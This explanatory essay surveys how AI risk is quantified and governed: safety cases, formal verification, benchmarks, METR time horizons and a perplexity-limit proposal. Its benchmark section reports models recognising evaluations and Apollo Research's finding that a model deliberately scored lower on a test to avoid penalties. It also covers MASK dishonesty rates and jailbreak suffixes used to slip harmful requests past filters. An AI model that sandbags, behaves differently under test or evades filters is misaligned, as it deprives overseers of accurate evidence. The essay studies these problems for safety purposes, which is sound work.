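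Experts can still disagree widely about AI risk after long discussion. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.38%. Their estimates barely changed over months of exchanging arguments.

Such figures can still justify attention. An informed person who puts the chance of extinction at either 1% or 10% has good reason to want something done. But the figures cannot support finer decisions, such as whether a particular safeguard has made a particular model safe enough.

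### The case for numbers and the case against

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that they make assumptions explicit. A critic of SaferAI's cyberattack models can identify the factor that looks wrong and recalculate the total. Numerical estimates also make forecasters accountable, because if events they rated at one in a thousand keep happening, others will see that the forecasts were wrong. Touzet and colleagues add that nuclear power and aviation made dramatic safety gains by basing their risk management on rigorous modelling.

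The comparison with aviation and nuclear power is disputed. Airliners owe much of their safety to decades of flying similar designs, and modelling helped reactors most by revealing particular weak points. Reactor analysts also start from the failure rates of parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network has no comparable parts, and that an AI system can develop new ways to fail by itself. They compare modelling an AI system to modelling a control system whose logic might rewrite itself while running. Unlike a valve, a model may also behave differently when it is being tested.

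In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues urged AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, which they called the Compton constant. The name refers to Arthur Compton, who helped lead the American atomic bomb project and was said to have approved the first test because the calculated chance of setting fire to the atmosphere was slightly below three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had done the calculation, later wrote that it had never produced such a probability. The reaction was impossible because the air would lose heat faster than the reaction could produce it. Bethe could rule it out because he understood the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of superintelligent AI.

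The lack of a failure record is the most serious objection to absolute figures. Ten years without a catastrophe would, by themselves, support an upper bound no lower than 26% a year, and the models at the end of the decade would differ greatly from those at the start. Any figure far below 26% has to come from an argument about how the models work.

There is still a good case for putting numbers on the parts that people can count, such as how often monitors catch planted misbehaviour and what share of a model's activity they cover. For the rest, breaking the risk into steps is useful even without numbers. Anthropic's risk model lets readers see how much depends on the claim about hidden reasoning, which they could not see from a single total.

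### Safety cases and the Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after an inquiry into the 1988 Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its own platform is safe instead of completing a regulator's checklist. Many AI researchers favour the approach because an argument can combine tests, monitoring and reasoning without reducing them to one probability. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds: the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it behaves well even when it could do harm, or a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe.

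Anthropic's report has a similar form, with numbered claims supported by smaller claims. METR's reviewers in effect accepted the argument from incapacity and doubted the others.

Touzet and colleagues object that safety cases do not try to list every scenario or estimate how likely each one is, so they cannot replace a risk model. The engineer Nancy Leveson also objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't.

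The loss of a British military aircraft is the standard warning about safety cases. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a very hot pipe near the tanks. The safety case that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed less than two years earlier should have identified this danger.

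The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated for the government, and his *Nimrod Review* (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer, the Ministry of Defence, the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off on the safety case without reading the reports.

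AI developers have a much shorter record to be complacent about, though METR's reliance on a few uneventful weeks shows how quickly a record can start to count as evidence. The role of independent adviser is a closer parallel. METR has read the arguments carefully and published its disagreements, but its agreements with developers let them withhold evidence, and its approval has no legal force.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers instead of defending a conclusion. He also wanted them to be short enough for the people responsible to read, whereas Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long.

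## Mathematical guarantees in AI governance

Some researchers want mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, which would be stronger evidence than a structured argument can give. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, called this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. In their plan, people write a specification, and AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets it. People keep control of the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines. Computer chips would not run any program without a valid proof.

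Having chips act on proofs would give proofs more authority than regulators have given any of the figures and scores in earlier cases. An official who doubts a risk figure can question it, but a chip would act on the proof automatically. A mistake in the specification would take effect wherever the chips were in use.

Tegmark and Omohundro base their "only path" claim on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of states, they infer that if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This inference holds for a complete formal description of a computer. But the proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one is weak evidence of a flaw. The theorem also doesn't cover a physical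 machine that departs from its description.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a broader family of methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They define a guaranteed safe system by three components and grade how rigorous each one is.

| Component | What it does | Low on the scale | High on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Predicts what the AI's actions will do | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | A model with a proof that it follows from the laws of physics |
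| Safety specification | States which outcomes are acceptable | People judging by intuition | A formal statement of everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Limits the chance that the AI breaks the specification, according to the world model | Informal testing | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The AI can remain a black box. For example, it might propose a schedule for a power grid. A separate program, often called a gatekeeper, accepts the schedule only if it comes with a proof that no line will overload in the world model. The guarantee can also be a probability. Martinez Suñe, who now works on a British programme based on these ideas, replied to critics that the approach does not promise a zero failure rate, because the specification can include a probability of harm.

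### What people can prove about a neural network

Gatekeepers are attractive partly because it is hard to prove things about the network itself. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked 45 small networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. For nearly all of them, they proved that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 units, and each unit either passes on its input or outputs zero. That gives $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of unit states, so a verification tool has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

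Tools have improved a great deal since. An annual competition for them has included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though most of its networks are far smaller. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said that a model with a few billion parameters is "very small" but still far beyond what such tools can usefully verify. He added that a proof may not apply to the real model if it treats the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact.

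Randomised smoothing avoids the size problem by running the network without looking inside it. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out its exact guarantee in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and gives the label that the network chooses most often. Let $p$ be the probability that the network chooses the top label and $\sigma$ the size of the noise. If someone alters the picture by a distance $d$, the probability can fall no lower than

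$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The label cannot change while this is above one half, which is true for every distance up to

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With noise of 0.25 and a top-label probability of 0.99, the radius is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or about 0.58.

The theorem guarantees that the label will not change within that distance, even if the label is wrong. A network that calls a stop sign a speed limit sign in 99% of the noisy copies gets the same radius as one that labels 99% of them correctly. The distance is also small. On the usual scale, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white moves the picture by $\sqrt{3}$ (about 1.73). The change made by a sticker on a real stop sign would be far outside the radius.

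The theorem is exact, but each certificate depends on a test because the system can only estimate $p$ by sampling. If the network gives the same label to all of 1,000 noisy copies, the rule of three supports a $p$ of at least 0.997, which gives a radius of 0.69. Doubling that radius would take more than 150 million copies, all with the same label.

Smoothing works on larger systems than the other tools because it only needs to run the network. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues applied it to an image system with more than 800 million parameters. They could certify the correct label within a distance of 0.5 for 71% of test photographs.

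Aounon Kumar and colleagues developed a comparable guarantee for language models in 2023. Attackers sometimes add a string of nonsense to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The researchers' method deletes pieces of the request and runs the filter on every shortened version, so an addition below a set length cannot hide a request that the filter would otherwise catch. The guarantee does not cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without the added text.

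### How much depends on the world model

A gatekeeper avoids these limits on size, but its proofs are only as good as its world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the loss. If the model has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe over $n$ steps keeps to its specification in the real world with a probability of at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

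Suppose a gatekeeper takes one step a second and its model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong at each step. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 92% for a day, and less than one in a trillion for a year. These figures are only lower limits, because many errors in the model would do no harm. But a guarantee of 99% for a year requires an error rate of about one in three billion steps. By the rule of three, engineers could confirm that rate directly only by watching the model for about 300 years without seeing an error, so the proof leaves them with the same testing problem as the makers of flight computers.

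Hatfield-Dodds's main objection is that a world model only shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather work out directly which dangers to worry about and why they might happen.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the model does not have to be exact. For example, it can specify that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the precise value. She also proposes proving safety for short periods and running a monitor that hands control to a cautious backup system when observations stop matching the model. Short periods make each proof easier, but renewing the proof every hour doesn't by itself lower the yearly risk from a wrong model. The monitor lowers that risk if it detects the error in time.

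Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but writes in the discussion below Ammann's reply that it would be "entirely pointless" for people who believed they had a guarantee. That is too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. His complaint is fairer as a criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", which another commenter, who works on the approach, calls a misnomer for something meant to be one layer of protection among several.

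### The DNA example

The argument over DNA synthesis machines shows how much less a guarantee can cover once someone writes its specification. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro described a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. In a provably safe world, they wrote, AI would synthesise only designs that were "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesis machines would run only with a proof of safety.

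Critics pointed out that predicting what a new virus does to a person would take a simulation of the human body. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds said the proposal would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had always assumed that something like a biosafety board, rather than the machine, would decide which sequences were safe and approve a list, and that the machine would provably make nothing else. This is much easier to prove than that a machine can work out which sequences are safe, and the proof would be worth having because today's machines could make dangerous sequences for a rogue AI. But it would show only that the machine keeps to the list, and the safety of the listed sequences would still depend on the board.

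Ammann suggests a more ambitious specification for ruling out infection. A verifier would check every protein in a virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and accept the virus only if none of its proteins could let it into a cell. This cautious rule would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only viral infection, so a gene for a toxin would need another specification.

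Ammann accepts that the approach is unsuitable for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open to specify formally. That excludes much of what AI companies sell. Hatfield-Dodds is frustrated that advocates point to well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, but to powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann answers that many narrow guarantees add up, and that verified software in power grids and other infrastructure would leave a rogue AI or its users with fewer ways to do damage. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it falls well short of showing that guarantees are the only path to controllable AI.

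### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run since mid-2024, first under David Dalrymple and then Ammann. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could be useful when it acts only through a gatekeeper, and so to build agreement that it should be deployed only in that way. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) announced that nine British teams would develop "quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems".

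The programme changed course that November. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay a specialist team to develop. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme and later moved its £18 million into tools for writing and checking proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann gave a second reason for the change in the programme's new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society harder to attack.

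By September 2026, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven of the theory teams' projects had closed. The theory teams aim to produce together a dissertation-length definition of languages for writing world models, specifications and proof certificates. A team working on medicine supply chains has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of its processes. The newest funding, £22 million, goes to eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets include the code on Android phones and the containment of AI agents.

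ARIA's main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, described these projects in December 2026 but named no finished verified system. This is not yet a failure, because the tool-building projects were planned to take 27 to 30 months, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the programme runs to the end of 2027. In early 2025 Hatfield-Dodds called the whole approach "vaporware" and said he would love to see a demonstration. He is still waiting for one on the scale that the 2024 proposal describes. The programme may well succeed in its current aim of having AI prove ordinary software correct.

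### Cheap proofs and the people who read specifications

AI has improved the prospects for verified software by reducing the work needed to produce proofs. AI systems now regularly produce machine-checked proofs of new mathematics, including the lattice results. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took engineers 11 person-years. If AI could write such a proof overnight, somebody would still have to read the 4,900 lines of specification and decide whether they describe the right behaviour. Ammann similarly writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

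Mathematicians have an advantage in checking that a formal statement matches what was intended. A famous conjecture has usually been public for decades, and many experts can judge whether the formal version matches it. Only a handful of people may be able to judge the specification of a company's payment software. There is no agreed formal statement of a goal such as never giving harmful advice.

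Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help reviewers assess specifications by criticising drafts and finding cases where two candidates give different answers. The danger is greatest when one AI system writes the program, the specification and the proof, because it could then prove something true but useless, as with the compressor that returns its input unchanged. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to remain responsible for specifications, with AI as an assistant.

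Amazon already sells a product that uses AI to translate written policies into formal logic. *The Great Security Update*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Amazon's Byron Cook and ARIA's incoming chief executive Kathleen Fisher, describes how the software turns a document such as a staff handbook into logical rules, which the customer tests and corrects. The product then checks an AI agent's answers against those rules. The check is a matter of logic, but translating the handbook and the agent's answers is not. When Amazon released the product widely in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". A proof is either valid or not, so the figure must cover the translation too. Publishing a figure below 100% was helpful, but customers need to know which rules and answers it came from.

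### Whether "proved safe" loses its conditions

Customers for the VIPER chip heard that it had been proved correct, but few of them learned what the proof left out. Users of the OCB2 encryption standard trusted a proof that didn't apply because the scheme violated its conditions. These cases suggest that people will repeat the claim that an AI system is "proved safe" without mentioning the specification and assumptions behind the proof.

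This prediction has had little chance to come true under current law. The EU's AI Act and the new state laws in California, New York and Illinois require tests, published safety frameworks, incident reports or audits from developers, but none requires a proof before a model is released. Until one does, a proof with a missing assumption cannot mislead a regulator very badly.

Some small examples show how easily funders, researchers and broadcasters leave out the conditions on a proof. In its funding call, on another page titled *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs under clearly stated threat models and assumptions. Innovate UK Business Connect, summarising the call in one sentence, promises products that "will be verified by AI" and tested by a team of attackers. ARIA staff titled a post *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, though a proof can only remove the kinds of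 bug that its specification rules out. The podcast's host introduced formal methods as able to fix particular weaknesses "once and for all", but Cook told him that people who prove a program correct "typically assume the microprocessor is correct". Wisakanto and colleagues write that the most dependable assurances about advanced AI will necessarily be provable ones, which is true only if the proof covers the danger in question. None of these statements decided whether a product was safe, and they don't show that anyone has come to harm.

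The word "verified" is likely to cause confusion sooner than "proved" because it has two meanings. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in regulation. Verification there most naturally means that somebody other than the developer checks the claims. To a software engineer, a verified system is one with a mathematical proof. A company could truthfully call a model verified because an outside firm had tested it for a week, and some buyers would assume there was a proof.

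Even a sound proof with all its conditions stated must apply to the system actually in use. Critics note that people who use a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the system answering them is the one the proof covers. Ammann treats this as an open problem for her programme. She writes that a regulator who accepts a company's proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question "and not some other system". Cryptographic methods can help, for example by having a chip sign a statement of which program it is running, but the regulator would then also have to trust the chip.

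## Benchmarks and capability measures in AI governance

AI developers have test scores for their models but seldom have proofs about them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Researchers built most benchmarks to track progress, and companies quote the scores in advertising. Some scores now also affect whether a company releases a model and what precautions it takes.

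### Where scores already decide something

Twelve developers had published safety policies by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of them define capability thresholds, mostly in words. For example, a threshold in Anthropic's policy at the time was whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. Someone then has to judge whether the test results amount to significant help. xAI and the coding company Magic rely much more on numbers.

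xAI's framework of August 2025 accepted a model for release if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with weapons. For the risk of losing control of a model, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. MASK first asks a model neutral questions to find out what it normally answers, then puts it under pressure to say something else. Grok 4 had a rate of 43%. Grok 4.1, which xAI released that November, reached 49% in its reasoning mode, so the newer model was less honest but still passed.

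Neither limit supports the conclusion that a model is safe. Nobody has shown that a model which lies under pressure 49% of the time is easier to control than one that does so 51% of the time. As for restricted queries, suppose a model answers 4% of them, and a criminal rewords a request 50 times. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance, the criminal gets an answer with a probability of

$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 87\%$$

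Magic used a benchmark score more modestly, only to decide when to test a model more closely, much as a compute threshold can be used. A model that scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, had to go through a full set of tests for dangerous abilities.

Regulators have so far let companies set their own risk thresholds. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice evaluate each model against risk tiers they define themselves, which must include at least one the model has not reached. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but sets none itself.

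One threshold in Anthropic's current policy is met when AI makes overall progress in capabilities twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic stated in documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its study of Anthropic, thinks the company has already met the threshold, based on the public version of the study.

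### How METR measures a time horizon

The capability measure that officials know best is probably METR's time horizon. It describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR assembles tasks that a computer can mark, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
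2. It pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses an expert's estimate.
3. It runs the AI agent six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the length at which the chance is 50%.

The curve is logistic. If $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the chance of completing a task that takes people a time $t$ is

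$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Take a horizon of 27 hours and, for simplicity, a slope $\beta$ of 1. The same curve then gives very different answers to people who need different levels of reliability:

| Chance of success | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 243 hours |
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 6 hours 45 minutes |
| 99% | 16 minutes |

The 50% figure is too optimistic for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, so the company should look at the bottom of the table. The figure also understates the risk for a regulator worried about hackers. The regulator should look at the top, because a hacker who can easily try ten times may be content with a 10% chance of success.

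Real curves can be flatter than this one. A forum comment by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a slope of about 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 30 seconds, but METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result, since a model cannot succeed 99% of the time if 2% of the tasks are broken.

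A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Assessing the risk from a particular dangerous task therefore requires knowing which group it is in.

METR itself warns against reading too much into the number. Its testers lack an employee's background, so they probably take longer than an expert doing a familiar job. The tasks are also cleaner than ordinary work. In a follow-up, agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

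Some official reports have described AI capabilities cautiously. The International AI Safety Report, written for about 30 governments, said in February 2026 that agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. That is close to METR's figures for the previous autumn's models at an 80% success rate, and far below the figures at a 50% success rate that made headlines.

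### The trend and the level

The growth rate of time horizons is better supported than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual testers, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR averages only successful attempts, and counting the failed ones raised the horizons by 28–47%.

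As with reactor risk figures, errors cancel out in a comparison only if they affect both sides about equally. If METR gave its harder tasks to its stronger testers, the error would grow with task length and distort the trend too. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more of METR's data.

Equal steps on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Rapid growth over the first range gave little indication of how long the second would take.

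People have also extrapolated METR's measure to work it does not cover. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such extrapolations with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. This is evidence against using METR's chart to predict how much real research AI can do, but it doesn't show that METR mismeasured its own tasks.

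### Running out of hard tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if its tests include tasks that the model often fails. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR (2026) had already warned in January that few tasks were still too hard for the newest models.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the model would be no better than its predecessor, which managed about five hours. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that METR's chart of time horizons turned the mood in the technology industry "from feverish to panicked". In May, METR added a notice to the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

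METR then built longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

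The full title of that work adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks are one cause. Timing three people on each of ten 27-hour tasks takes 810 hours of skilled work. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a set of tasks four times longer than today's horizon will be long enough to measure them for about seven months.

The other cause is that much of the remaining work has no answer a computer can check. METR therefore added tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on such tasks, but a human panel's opinion of an evaluation is harder to repeat than an automatic mark. METR has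 to give up some of the mechanical objectivity that made its chart persuasive to measure the abilities that now matter most.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their names promise

Time horizons have been scrutinized more closely than most AI benchmarks. In 2025 Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Many of the benchmarks were presented as measuring broad qualities such as reasoning or safety without defining them clearly, and only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. An earlier review of 24 benchmarks by Anka Reuel and colleagues found that most did not report whether differences between models were statistically significant.

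Chance variation matters when a score triggers a decision. If a benchmark has 1,000 independent questions, luck alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. Grok 4.1's 49% on MASK was therefore too close to xAI's limit to show which side of it the model was really on.

Another weakness is contamination, which happens when a benchmark's questions and answers get into a model's training data. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about a thousand new problems to match a popular set of school arithmetic questions that had been online for years. Some model families did clearly worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models did about as well on both sets, so contamination did not explain their scores.

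Benchmarks also saturate when the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of hard mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced the hardest tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has seen many of its problems, although Epoch withheld some as a check. The rise still reflects real ability, since AI systems now prove new mathematics.

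Whether saturation is dangerous depends on what a high score triggers. If it triggers extra precautions, every new model must meet them once the benchmark is saturated, which costs money but errs on the side of safety. If a high score counts as a pass, as in a test of honesty or of refusing dangerous requests, every new model passes, including any whose faults the test misses.

### Models that recognise a test

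An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

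A model that recognises a test distorts the result only if it then behaves differently. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that some models do. It gave them an arithmetic test along with documents describing what would follow from the score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% right when the documents described rewards for good results and 34% when they described penalties for them, though nobody had told it to do badly. Apollo designed the situation to tempt the models, so the experiment shows that models can hold back, but not how often they do so in ordinary evaluations.

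The experiment matters for capability thresholds because a high score on a test of dangerous abilities brings restrictions. A company that wants to release its product has a similar incentive to score low, and can do so by not trying very hard to draw out what the model can do. In advertising it has the opposite incentive, so it may test the same model hard for its launch announcement and gently for its safety report. The EU Code tells signatories to guard against both weak testing and deception by the model, but it offers no dependable method for guarding against deception.

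### A proposal to limit AI by perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of measure, and Anthropic challenged it within two weeks. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code, and is rewarded for success. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the next token after pretraining.

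Suppose the model reads $N$ tokens that it has not seen before and gives a probability $p_i$ to each token that actually comes next. Its log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and its perplexity is $e^{L}$. A lower number is better. A log-perplexity of 0.7 means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

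OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that a model's general intelligence comes mainly from predictive training, and that other techniques harness it. He therefore wants developers to share their models' log-perplexity, and he published OpenAI's own results. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, along with models that are better at noticing evaluations. He wants developers to stay within "common limits" until they can understand and monitor models better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage.

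Across the window, the typical probability that a model gives to the right token rises by only one percentage point, from 49.7% to 50.7%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which value. A limit could stop models from passing a number, but nobody could tell from that number what a model beyond it could do.

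OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human ability and letting developers raise the limits after demonstrating adequate safeguards. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

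OpenAI's data cover 13 models and a test set taken from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times faster. Mowshowitz notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

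METR's time horizons, by contrast, have been growing about twice as fast as they did on average between 2019 and 2025. Depending on the measure, progress may have sped up twofold or sevenfold. The two measures come from different sets of models, but the difference complicates Anthropic's threshold, which depends on whether progress has doubled in speed.

### What the reply showed, and what past tests predict

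Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures. He called pretraining loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

One objection to a perplexity limit is that it doesn't account for anything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives examples using Anthropic's combined capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's graph, because GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little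 in perplexity despite being almost three years apart.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could worsen a model's perplexity on purpose without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), from a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to a letter that appears in text.

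A less obvious trick would work too. If a model gave a probability of $10^{-20}$ to one token in every thousand, its log-perplexity would rise by about

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times \ln 10^{20} \approx 0.046$$

That is more than twice the width of Pachocki's window, and equals about three and a half months of progress at the 2026 rate.

European car makers mostly relied on choices that the test rules allowed instead of cheating openly. A perplexity limit leaves similar choices open, including the test data, the training method and how a developer divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 13 tokens and the other into ten, the first has a log-perplexity 23% lower. An agreed unit such as the character would fix this, and OpenAI's staff quickly said that adjustment was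 easy. Still, the example shows that a company could change its score a lot before anybody called it cheating.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to make models misbehave. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. The car tests would lead one to expect this shift, because manufacturers put their effort into whatever the test did not measure. Both companies have an interest in which measure is adopted, but Kaplan's examples are OpenAI's own models, and the shift towards reinforcement learning happened before anyone proposed a limit.

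If companies do adopt a perplexity limit, the record suggests watching for two signs: scores clustering just within the limit, and models with the same perplexity becoming steadily more capable. The second would be visible sooner than it was with cars, because outsiders can test a model within days of its release. But they cannot test models that a company keeps for its own use, which may matter most.

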